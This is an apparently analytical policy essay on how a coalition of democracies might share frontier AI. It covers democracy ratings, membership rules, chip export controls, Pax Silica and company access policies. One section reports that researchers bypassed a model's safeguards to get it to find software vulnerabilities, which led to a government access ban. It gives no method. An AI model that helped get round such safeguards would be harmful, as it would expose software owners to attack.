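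Jared Cohen, who ran a technology unit at Google, and Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, published a related plan in Foreign Affairs in late 2020. They proposed an informal group of twelve "techno-democracies" to coordinate policy on supply chains, technical standards, AI and surveillance tools. Each member had to be a democracy and strong in technology. The first members would be the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

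The list omits Taiwan and the Netherlands, despite their hold on the chip supply chain. Telecoms equipment was the main worry in 2020, which explains the inclusion of Finland and Sweden, the homes of Nokia and Ericsson. Two years later, when the United States restricted chip sales to China, the Dutch mattered far more. A club built around one technology can choose its members sensibly and still need different ones soon afterwards.

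President Biden's first Summit for Democracy, held online in December 2021, had about 110 invitees, and the White House published no rule for choosing them. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, classed about 70% of the invitees as "free" that year, most of the others as "partly free", and three (Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo) as "not free".

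No cut-off score could have produced that list. Pakistan, with 37 points out of 100, was invited but declined. Hungary, with 69, was not invited and then blocked a joint EU contribution. Leaving out Tunisia made sense even though it was still rated "free", because its president had suspended parliament in July and the rating did not yet reflect this. Officials who use judgement can correct for an outdated score, but they can also favour a useful partner, and without a published rule outsiders cannot tell which they have done.

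Governments made around 750 commitments after the first summit. There is no reliable count of how many they kept, because they reported their own progress, if at all, and the organisers created no body to check them. The United States announced $424 million for democracy programmes in 2021 and another $690 million in 2023. At the second summit, in March 2023, only 73 of about 120 invited governments endorsed the joint declaration, and some of those rejected parts of it.

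The most concrete results came from small groups within the summits. Eleven governments agreed in 2023 to work together against the misuse of commercial spyware, and six more had joined by the third summit, in Seoul in March 2024. A similar group adopted a voluntary code on using export controls to keep surveillance technology away from governments that would abuse it. These agreements followed Haig's logic, since the governments that cared about a specific problem could sign up without waiting for the other hundred.

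*The Illiberal International* found that the three summits generated little enthusiasm among civil society groups and even less public attention. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who hosted the summit in Seoul, declared martial law nine months later. South Korea's parliament voted it down within hours, and the constitutional court later removed him from office. The episode is good evidence that South Korea's democracy is resilient, but it does little to support the idea that membership of a club deters backsliding.

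The United States did not continue the project after Biden left office. In July 2025 the State Department told its diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections or on other countries' democratic values. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the department's next human rights report was lenient towards favoured governments such as El Salvador's while condemning adversaries such as Venezuela.

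### What a coalition built on AI would inherit

Members of a coalition of democracies can become less democratic. Daalder and Lindsay wanted to admit only countries where a return to autocracy was unthinkable, and they wanted India as one of four leading sponsors. *The Illiberal International* now places India among the governments "on the authoritarian spectrum" and describes President Trump as an illiberal leader within a historically democratic state. Both judgements are debatable, but if careful scholars could be this wrong about their safest cases within twenty years, an AI coalition should not give its members irrevocable benefits on the assumption that they will stay democratic.

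A coalition also cannot assume that democracies will agree about China. India, Brazil and South Africa kept their distance from the league because they had neighbours, trade and memories of Western rule to consider. Those reasons still apply, and a demand to stop buying Chinese AI would be harder for such countries to accept than signing the Warsaw Declaration was.

The later plans also all depended on the US government. McCain's League was abandoned when his campaign failed, and the summits stopped when Biden's presidency ended. A promise to share AI benefits for decades would have to last through several changes of American government.

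An AI coalition would differ from the earlier leagues in what members could gain. The Community and the summits offered little beyond participation. McCain, Daalder and Lindsay promised open markets, but no government put that into practice. The EU offered access to its markets and a great deal of money, and countries in central and eastern Europe rewrote their laws to join. An AI coalition could offer chips and frontier models, so it could expect many more applicants than the earlier leagues had, and it could punish a member by cutting off supplies.

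An AI entente would also need fewer members. The leagues proposed in the 2000s relied on democracies' share of the world economy, which has since shrunk. *The Illiberal International* cites figures showing that governments on the authoritarian spectrum produced 46% of world output in 2022, up from 24% in 1992. Chip production is far more concentrated, so half a dozen governments could run an effective embargo without the support of India or Brazil.

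The closest precedent for a coalition that controls advanced chips is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. CoCom controlled scarce goods and lasted much longer than any league of democracies. But it chose its members for their usefulness against the Soviet Union. Portugal belonged while it was a dictatorship, and Greece remained a member after its army seized power in 1967. A chip coalition would likewise be tempted to admit autocracies that had money, energy or a good location to offer.

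## Which states would count as democracies?

To avoid admitting useful dictatorships, as CoCom did, a coalition would need a written rule for deciding which states are democracies. It could borrow one from any of three organisations that rate nearly every country each year: the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg, Freedom House in Washington, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a London research company in the same group as *The Economist*. Their 2026 editions, which cover events up to the end of 2025, agree about the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, but disagree about India, Hungary and Singapore, and about how much democracy has declined in the United States.

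### How the three measures work

V-Dem relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, who answer detailed questions such as how independent a country's judges are and how often its officials harass journalists. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 61% of these experts were born in or live in the main country they rate.

V-Dem tries to find at least five coders for each question about a country, and they often disagree. It combines their answers using a statistical model similar to the ones examiners use to score tests. The model estimates how strict and how consistent each coder is, and gives more weight to the consistent ones. Many coders also rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, which helps to show whether a coder in Japan and a coder in Brazil mean the same thing by "mostly free". The result is a best estimate with a margin of error,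 which is wider where coders disagree more.

V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The electoral index, *E*, covers elections, voting rights, and freedom of speech and association. The liberal component, *L*, covers the courts, the legislature's checks on the executive, and equal civil liberties. The overall Liberal Democracy Index is

0.25*P* + 0.25*L* + 0.5*PL*, where *P* is *E* raised to the power of 1.585.

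The Netherlands has an *E* of 0.83 and an *L* of 0.94. That makes *P* 0.744, and the index comes to 0.186 + 0.235 + 0.350, or 0.77. Half the weight is on the product of *P* and *L*, so good elections cannot fully make up for weak courts.

A separate scheme, which three V-Dem researchers published in 2018, sorts countries into four classes:

- A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its chief executive.
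- An electoral autocracy has them, but they are not free and fair, or the country lacks basic freedoms.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and an *E* above 0.5.
- A liberal democracy also has an *L* above 0.8, and coders must rate its access to justice and the predictability of its laws highly.

V-Dem's steering committee has not endorsed these classes. In a commentary in the same volume, four of the project's five principal investigators write that the breakpoints are "arbitrary" and can separate countries that are very similar. Nord and colleagues partly address this by marking the countries whose margin of error crosses a breakpoint. They count 87 democracies, but the true number could be from 74 to 95.

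Freedom House scores each country on 25 questions, each worth up to four points, for a maximum of 100. Ten questions cover political rights and 15 cover civil liberties. Outside analysts propose the scores, which expert advisers and regional specialists then check. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026) describes the final product as the consensus of the analysts, advisers, specialists and Freedom House staff. Readers therefore see the agreed score but not how much the analysts disagreed. A country's status as Free, Partly Free or Not Free depends on its two subtotals together, so there is no single pass mark.

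The EIU scores countries from 0 to 10 by averaging their scores in five categories, which cover 60 questions. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, a country scoring above 8 is a full democracy, 6 to 8 a flawed democracy, 4 to 6 a hybrid regime, and anything lower an authoritarian regime. EIU analysts answer most of the questions, and opinion surveys supply some of the rest. The EIU does not publish who scored each country or how they settled disagreements.

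Two of the five EIU categories, political participation and political culture, have little to do with whether a government can be trusted with powerful AI. In EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), Denmark rose from seventh place to third mainly because Danes had more confidence in their government after its stand-off with the United States over Greenland.

### Eleven states under each measure

The table below uses the 2026 editions to classify eleven states that an AI coalition might want as members. The EIU moved seven countries to a different class that year, and Freedom House announced new statuses for three. None of those countries is in the table, so where the new editions do not give a state's label, the table uses last year's.

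| State | What it could contribute | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strongest models, chip design | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free | Flawed democracy |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Liberal democracy | Free | Flawed democracy |
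| Taiwan | Manufacture of advanced chips | Liberal democracy | Free | Full democracy |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's main base | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free | Full democracy |
| Israel | Chip design | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free | Flawed democracy |
| India | Engineers, a very large market | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Hungary | A vote in the EU | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
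| Singapore | Data centres, a trading hub | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy, data centres | Closed autocracy | Not Free | Authoritarian |

Moving the line changes the coalition a great deal.

| Entry rule | States admitted from the eleven |
|---|---|
| EIU full democracies | Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
| V-Dem liberal democracies | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
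| V-Dem electoral or liberal democracies | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, United States, United Kingdom, Israel |
| Freedom House Free | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, United States, United Kingdom, Israel |
| EIU flawed or full democracies | All except the United Arab Emirates |
| Freedom House Free or Partly Free | All except the United Arab Emirates |

The strictest membership rules would exclude the United States. A club limited to states that V-Dem classes as liberal democracies would include the countries that make the lithography machines, the memory and most of the advanced chips, but none of the three companies with the strongest models. No advocate of a democracies-first strategy has proposed such a club.

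The middle rules give Amodei and Anthropic roughly the coalition they describe, with the whole chip supply chain inside it. Giving borderline countries the benefit of the doubt has the same effect, because the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel all fall within V-Dem's margin of error for liberal democracy, while India, Hungary and Singapore do not. A coalition that allowed for measurement error could therefore call itself a group of liberal democracies and still include the United States. Requiring any two of the three raters to call a state democratic or Free would produce the same seven members.

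India is a harder case because the rules in the table that admit it also admit Hungary and Singapore. A coalition could require a minimum score instead of a class, but a minimum EIU score of 7 would have admitted India one year and excluded it the next, when its score fell by 0.33 to 6.96. No rule in the table separates the United States from Israel, and none admits the United Arab Emirates.

The ratings are also out of date for part of each year. All three were set before Hungary's election of April 2026, and a coalition that used them in December would be judging Hungary on a record already a year old.

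### How the raters see the United States

V-Dem recorded by far the largest fall. Nord and colleagues put the United States at 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index for 2025, down from 0.75 in 2024, and ranked it 51st of 179 countries, down from 20th. They call this the largest one-year drop in American history, in data that go back to 1789. For the first time in more than 50 years, the country was not classed as a liberal democracy. Its *E* of 0.74 implies a liberal component of roughly 0.74, below the 0.8 required for that class.

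The score is the same as in 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act, but the faults are different. In the early 1960s, many Black Americans could not vote. In 2025, the largest decline was in Congress's control of the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61. President Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

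The election scores barely moved, partly because V-Dem's coders reassess them only in election years. The 2025 scores reflect the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. The next edition will be the first to include the November 2026 midterms.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the United States Free, with 81 points out of 100, made up of 32 out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties. The score fell by three points, tying with Bulgaria's for the largest drop among the 88 Free countries, to its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) attributes the decline to gridlock in Congress, presidents acting alone, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption. It also reports that the score has fallen by 12 points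 in two decades, under both parties. The United States now has the same score as South Africa and a lower one than South Korea, according to eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*.

EIU analysts lowered the United States' score by 0.2 to 7.65 out of 10 and its rank by six places to 34th. They have called it a flawed democracy since 2016. Its score for how well the government functions fell from 6.43 to 5.71, its lowest ever, after mass dismissals of civil servants and major decisions made with little debate. But turnout in 2024 was the second highest in over a century, and the analysts credit the courts with limiting the damage. They would be surprised if the country became a hybrid regime.

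On a common scale of 0 to 100, V-Dem's score fell 18 points, Freedom House's fell three and the EIU's fell two. The comparison is rough because the scales measure slightly different things, but most of the gap probably comes from how each organisation calculates its score. V-Dem gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive and to free expression, where most of the decline took place. Freedom House spreads its points over 25 questions, and the EIU bases a fifth of its score on participation, which stayed high.

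All three agree that the United States became less democratic in 2025 but was still a democracy at the end of it. Steven Levitsky, a Harvard political scientist cited by Nord and colleagues, goes further and considers the American system a type of authoritarianism. V-Dem's principal investigators, who object to "inflated language" elsewhere in the volume, accept that the American decline was real and call it the year's big story.

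### Can a coalition rely on expert opinion?

All these ratings rest on judgement, and raters can share a bias. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested whether the world had become less democratic using facts that need little interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lost elections and by how much, whether leaders evaded term limits, and how many journalists governments jailed or killed. Together, these indicators showed little global decline over the previous decade, while expert ratings showed a clear one. Little and Meng suggested that heavy news coverage of backsliding might have made raters more pessimistic or stricter. They accepted that some countries had become less democratic, and that leaders might have found subtler ways to undermine democracy that their indicators would miss.

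Researchers from V-Dem replied in the same journal that such facts cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing and combining them still takes judgement. For example, a government that frightens reporters into silence has fewer reporters to jail, and one that takes over the television stations can keep holding elections and winning them by ordinary margins. The researchers also looked for evidence that V-Dem's coders had become gloomier over time, and found little.

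Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "global decline". Nord and colleagues weight countries by population and find that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level, largely because of India and now the United States. The principal investigators prefer to count every country equally. By that measure, the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The EIU reports a slight improvement. Expert-based results can therefore be fairly consistent with Little and Meng's about the typical country while showing a steep fall in a few large ones.

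The dispute matters more for where to set a fixed pass mark than for which countries are most democratic. If coders everywhere became stricter, countries just above the mark could fall below it without having changed. A coalition could guard against this by ranking countries, or by requiring two raters to agree for two years running. It could also check hard facts, such as whether a defeated leader left office. But such checks would be slow to catch an American-style problem, since a president can ignore Congress for two years before voters can respond.

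### Rules for entry, suspension and expulsion

A rule based only on the trend in a state's freedom score, and not its level, would flag the United States and pass China. In 2025 Freedom House took three points from America's score and left China's unchanged at 9. Trends make more sense as a warning about existing members. V-Dem already has a method for this, which identifies a country as becoming more autocratic when small yearly falls in *E* add up to more than 0.1. In 2025 it flagged 44 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Hungary.

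Acting on each downgrade immediately would be a mistake. After President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, V-Dem moved South Korea out of its liberal class and the EIU downgraded it to a flawed democracy. A year later V-Dem had restored it to the liberal class, but the EIU had not upgraded it. A coalition that admitted only V-Dem's liberal democracies would have dropped South Korea and kept the United States in 2025, then readmitted South Korea and dropped the United States in 2026. Companies plan chip factories over many years and could not keep up with such changes in membership. A multi-year average, or a grace period of two or three years, would work better.

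Outside raters could decide which states qualify, which would spare members from grading one another. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, has long used Freedom House scores to help decide which poor countries qualify for its grants. But access to frontier chips would be worth far more than an aid grant, so governments would try to influence the scores. In 2021 the World Bank scrapped its ranking of business climates after investigators found that staff had improved China's position under pressure from the bank's leaders. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so a state could lose its membership over a score that was later revised upwards.

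Leaving the decision to members lets friendly governments protect each other, as they did in the Community of Democracies. As a reasonable compromise, a low score could trigger a review by an independent panel, which would hear from the government concerned and publish its reasons. The panel's finding would stand unless a large majority of the other members voted against it. This would avoid the single-government veto that protected Hungary in the EU.

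A suspension rule is easier to write for coups than for slow decline. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras within a week of its 2009 coup, under a charter that lets two-thirds of the members suspend a state whose democratic order has broken down. A coup happens on a known date, but an elected leader who gradually takes control of the courts and the press may never give the other members an obvious moment to act. For such cases the coalition could set escalating penalties, starting with a public warning, then a halt to new chip shipments, then a loss of votes, and finally expulsion. The early steps would matter most, because an expelled state would keep the chips it already had.

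Expelling a founder would be much harder. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, admitted Russia in 1996 and expelled it in March 2022. So large members can be expelled, but Russia had become steadily less democratic at home for more than two decades and lost its membership only after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Removing the United States from an AI coalition would be even harder. The remaining members would lose the strongest models and the leading chip designers, and Washington could retaliate because Dutch lithography machines depend on American parts. A threat of expulsion would therefore not be believable. The other members would do better to negotiate their own right to leave at the start. For example, if the panel found against the United States, they could be free to sell machines and memory chips to anyone. Washington would probably resist such a clause, but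 without one the rules would bind every member except the United States, which has the most power to abuse.

Useful allies raise a similar difficulty. The United Arab Emirates fails every test in the table, yet it has money and energy that a coalition building data centres would want. One option is to admit it as an associate that can buy chips under inspection but has no vote. Calling it a full member would be worse, because every other applicant would learn that the criteria were negotiable.

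### Ratings, pledges and Amodei's standards

A coalition could avoid ratings by letting states declare themselves democratic and sign a pledge, as the Princeton Project's Concert of Democracies would have done. This is quick and avoids offending governments. India, Hungary and Singapore could all have signed. But a pledge is easy to make, and when the reward is chips, a state has a strong incentive to sign even if it doesn't intend to keep its word.

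The entry standards in Amodei's June 2026 essay are more demanding than a pledge and narrower than a democracy rating. A rating averages many things, so high turnout can partly offset abuse of surveillance. Amodei's safeguards work more like a list of separate requirements, so a country with excellent elections would still fail if its police could use fully autonomous weapons at home. The requirements also address more directly the dangers that an AI coalition exists to prevent, and a government seeking to join would know which laws to change.

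V-Dem classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy, meaning it holds multiparty elections but falls short on their fairness or on basic freedoms. Singapore has a capable legal system and could pass laws on autonomous weapons and data without making its elections fairer or its press freer. It would have to change how it is governed to qualify under a V-Dem rule, but might only have to change how its government uses AI to qualify under Amodei's. Whether that would be enough depends on how strictly the coalition read the requirement that courts and legislators be able to overrule the executive.

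Checking compliance would be harder than reading the laws. Police forces and intelligence services use surveillance tools in secret, and Amodei wants each member to keep full authority over its own affairs. He does not explain how such a coalition could inspect a member's security services, or what it would do if one refused. Raters have less trouble because they can draw on press reports and local experts without the government's permission. A coalition could use the ratings as an early warning and the safeguards as the legal test.

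Amodei would have like-minded democracies join first, which also favours the early members. The safeguards are supposed to apply to everyone, but the founders would be sharing chips before anybody had checked whether they met the safeguards, while later members would have to qualify first. The founders could correct this by giving themselves a deadline, perhaps two years, to pass the safeguards into law or lose access to new chip shipments. The United States would then have to close the loophole that lets its agencies buy citizens' data in bulk.

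## How have governments and companies chosen their AI partners so far?

Governments and AI companies began choosing partners before there was an agreed rule for who could join. Four considerations could explain their choices: a partner's regime type, its alliance with the United States, the money it could bring, and security, meaning the risk that chips or models would reach a rival or an attacker. Official statements are weak evidence of which of these mattered, because officials call almost every partner "trusted". A better test is to compare countries that are alike in one of these respects and see whether they were treated the same.

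### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips to nearly every country. The United States and 18 partners formed a top tier, where companies could ship chips almost freely. A bottom tier held the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which already could not buy the chips. All other countries, more than 100, were in a middle tier.

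Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains the limits on the middle tier. A company there could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could receive 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could exceed the country cap if they met strict security standards, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The limits left most countries plenty of room for ordinary commercial use, but were meant to keep the largest computing clusters, the kind that train frontier models, in the United States and the top tier.

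All 18 partners were democracies, but many other democracies were left out. Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India shared the middle tier with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The rule divided the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 outside it. Military alliances don't explain the list either. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was left out, while Ireland, which has no military alliances, was included. The Commerce Department's general explanation, which did not mention elections, was that the favoured governments guarded against chip diversion and that their AI industries would serve shared security interests.

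This is still the closest any government has come to a democracies-first rule, because it put no autocracy in the top tier. But it gave middle-tier countries no procedure for earning promotion. Carnegie recommended adding one, partly to counter the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently. It also recommended putting the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland in the top tier and raising India's cap.

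The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule, complaining among other things that it downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-class status.

### The Gulf agreements

President Trump was in Riyadh that day, at the start of a tour of the Gulf. According to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the tour led to an agreement with the UAE that included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, larger than any then operating, and American help to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The paper also describes agreements between American and Saudi companies covering more than $80 billion of investment.

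A single year of the planned Emirati imports would have been ten times the three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule set for a middle-tier country. The difference in computing power would have been even larger, because the newer chips are faster. The comparison slightly exaggerates the change, since American cloud companies were to run most of the chips and could have exceeded the cap under the old rule too. Deliveries also began slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

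Neither country holds competitive national elections, so regime type cannot have helped them. Both offered energy and a lot of capital, and the UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Security concerns also shaped the terms. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings to win American business, and the November approvals came with security and reporting requirements.

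Supporters of the agreements argued that if Washington refused to sell, the Gulf states would eventually buy from China. Carnegie objected that generous deals would move a strategic industry to states that do not share American interests or values, and would use up Washington's leverage over them. CNAS took a middle position. It wanted the spread of AI to rest on "trusted democratic technologies", yet its six recommended priority partners included the UAE and Saudi Arabia alongside Brazil, India, Australia and Britain. It proposed keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and supplying less powerful clusters elsewhere.

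That division resembles Aschenbrenner's plan, in which autocracies share the benefits of frontier AI but do not build it. A five-gigawatt data center campus fits that plan poorly, because the same chips can serve customers or train a frontier model, and the host government could in principle seize them.

### From rationing chips to selling AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the "full AI technology stack". Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for particular foreign markets, and the government supports the best proposals with financing and diplomacy. The earlier Diffusion Rule was based on which countries could be trusted with chips. The export programme instead aims to win customers before they buy Chinese technology, largely regardless of their form of government.

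In December 2025, the administration began building a group of partner countries alongside its sales effort. Pax Silica ("silicon peace") is a State Department initiative to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The opening lines of the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* commit its signatories to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed at the launch. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

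The Tech Capital reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, called it a "coalition of capabilities", and the membership fits that description well. American officials wanted Japan for advanced manufacturing, South Korea for semiconductors, Singapore for logistics and Australia for minerals. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. According to Gulf News' *Pax Silica*, Washington wanted them for their energy reserves and sovereign wealth. Kazakhstan, a large producer of minerals, joined in June. None of the main ratings classes Qatar, the UAE or Kazakhstan as a democracy, and the raters disagree about Singapore and India.

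Some democracies, including Taiwan and Canada, are only observers. Taiwan has chip factories and took part in the launch, but many signatories do not recognise it as a state, which is probably why it is not a full member. Singapore and Kazakhstan are members but also belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a rival body that China sponsors.

India's case separates regime type from the other considerations. Washington left India out of the Pax Silica semiconductor alliance in December 2025, invited it in January and admitted it on 20 February. India's system of government did not change in those ten weeks, but tensions with Washington over tariffs and India's purchases of Russian oil eased, as Roy (2026) reported in *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*.

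Gulf News describes Pax Silica as part of an American policy to stay 18 months ahead of rivals, with members getting preferred access to advanced chips and frontier models. Anthropic hopes for a lead of about the same length. The promise of preferred access no longer held by the end of the group's first summer.

### Company rules

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. It presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", by which it meant AI that protects democratic principles, including preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Two weeks later OpenAI named the UAE as its first partner. OpenAI and several other companies would build a one-gigawatt cluster on the new Abu Dhabi campus, and the Emiratis would match the investment with money for American data centres.

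OpenAI could answer that "democratic" describes the technology and the rules built into it, not the customer. Later partners, such as Norway, Britain and South Korea, fit the label better. But if the programme is open to the UAE, being a democracy cannot be a condition of entry. The condition would have to be some limit on what the host government does with the system, and OpenAI did not announce one that outsiders could check.

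Anthropic tightened its restrictions in September 2025. It already refused to sell its models in China, but Chinese companies could still use them through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic said such companies could face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, and it estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

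Anthropic justified the ban partly by pointing to authoritarian control, so regime type was part of its reasoning, but it does not settle who gets access. Anthropic sells its models in the UAE, whose government could also put pressure on a company it owns. Chinese firms differ in that their government is a rival of the United States with a frontier AI industry of its own. Still, of all these cases, the ban is the clearest example of someone giving up money to keep to a rule.

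### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It put Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale, and limited Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals.

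The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It made no exception for allies, so the ban applied to a British bank and a Canadian student in Boston as well as a Chinese state agency. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

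The government cited national security. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order kept allies from using an ability that China already had.

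Politics may also have played a part. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Earlier in the year he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to remove certain protections. If this reading is right, European customers were affected by a domestic US dispute, and no membership rule for a coalition of democracies would have protected them.

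Allied governments objected within days. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed overreliance on a few models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option (Axios, 2026, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Andrea Renda, a Brussels policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

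The G7 leaders happened to be meeting in France that week. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. According to The National (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that sharing was in both sides' interest because Europe and America already use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. Membership of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had not secured the access she was seeking.

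The government eased the ban in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after an absence of almost three weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. In early July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reported that European allies were still pressing for access to Mythos, which had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. Only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate it early. During the delay, the others could not use the best available tool to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

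Pax Silica kept growing while the ban was in force. On 25 June, the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the EU had signed the declaration. At a Pax Silica event the same day, Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The EU's decision to sign during the ban suggests that allies had few alternatives in the short run.

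Governments may look for alternatives to American AI in the longer run. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right responded to the US ban on exporting Anthropic's most advanced models by calling for AI sovereignty (Shamir 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). The EU had launched a plan to depend less on foreign technology earlier that month, so the ban strengthened an existing movement. Forty-six countries are spending public money on about 135 sovereign AI projects, by the count in Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

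Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' communications. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad. European courts have since struck down two transatlantic data agreements. Kerry expects a rule that treated allies as adversaries to do similar damage, even though it lasted only weeks. The parallel is plausible, but Europeans could store their data elsewhere, whereas they have no frontier model of their own to use instead.

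The rules for future releases remain unclear. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-October the administration had an unpublished framework for reviewing new models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally therefore cannot know how to qualify for access.

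### Chips for China and the bills in Congress

The US government has also allowed chip sales to China, its main rival. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but it was much better than any chip Nvidia could legally sell in China before.

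The AI Overwatch Act is largely a response to that decision. It would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China and other named adversaries somewhat like arms sales, giving Congress 30 days to block a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to two. The MATCH Act would set a deadline for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they missed it, the act would extend American restrictions to their companies.

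Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. If the outgoing Congress does not pass them by early January, they will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

The MATCH Act would test allies by their conduct, because being a democracy would not spare the Netherlands from penalties if it kept servicing Chinese factories. The act also risks weakening allies' cooperation. Carnegie warned in 2025 that if Washington treated close partners harshly over chips, Japan and the Netherlands might be slow to restrict machine exports or even loosen the controls they already had.

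### Which consideration decided?

| Case | Regime type | Alliance | Money | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | All top-tier states were democracies, but many democracies missed out | Helped, but some NATO members missed out | Minor | Main reason |
| Gulf agreements, May 2025 | No role | Partners without a mutual defence treaty | Main reason | Set the conditions |
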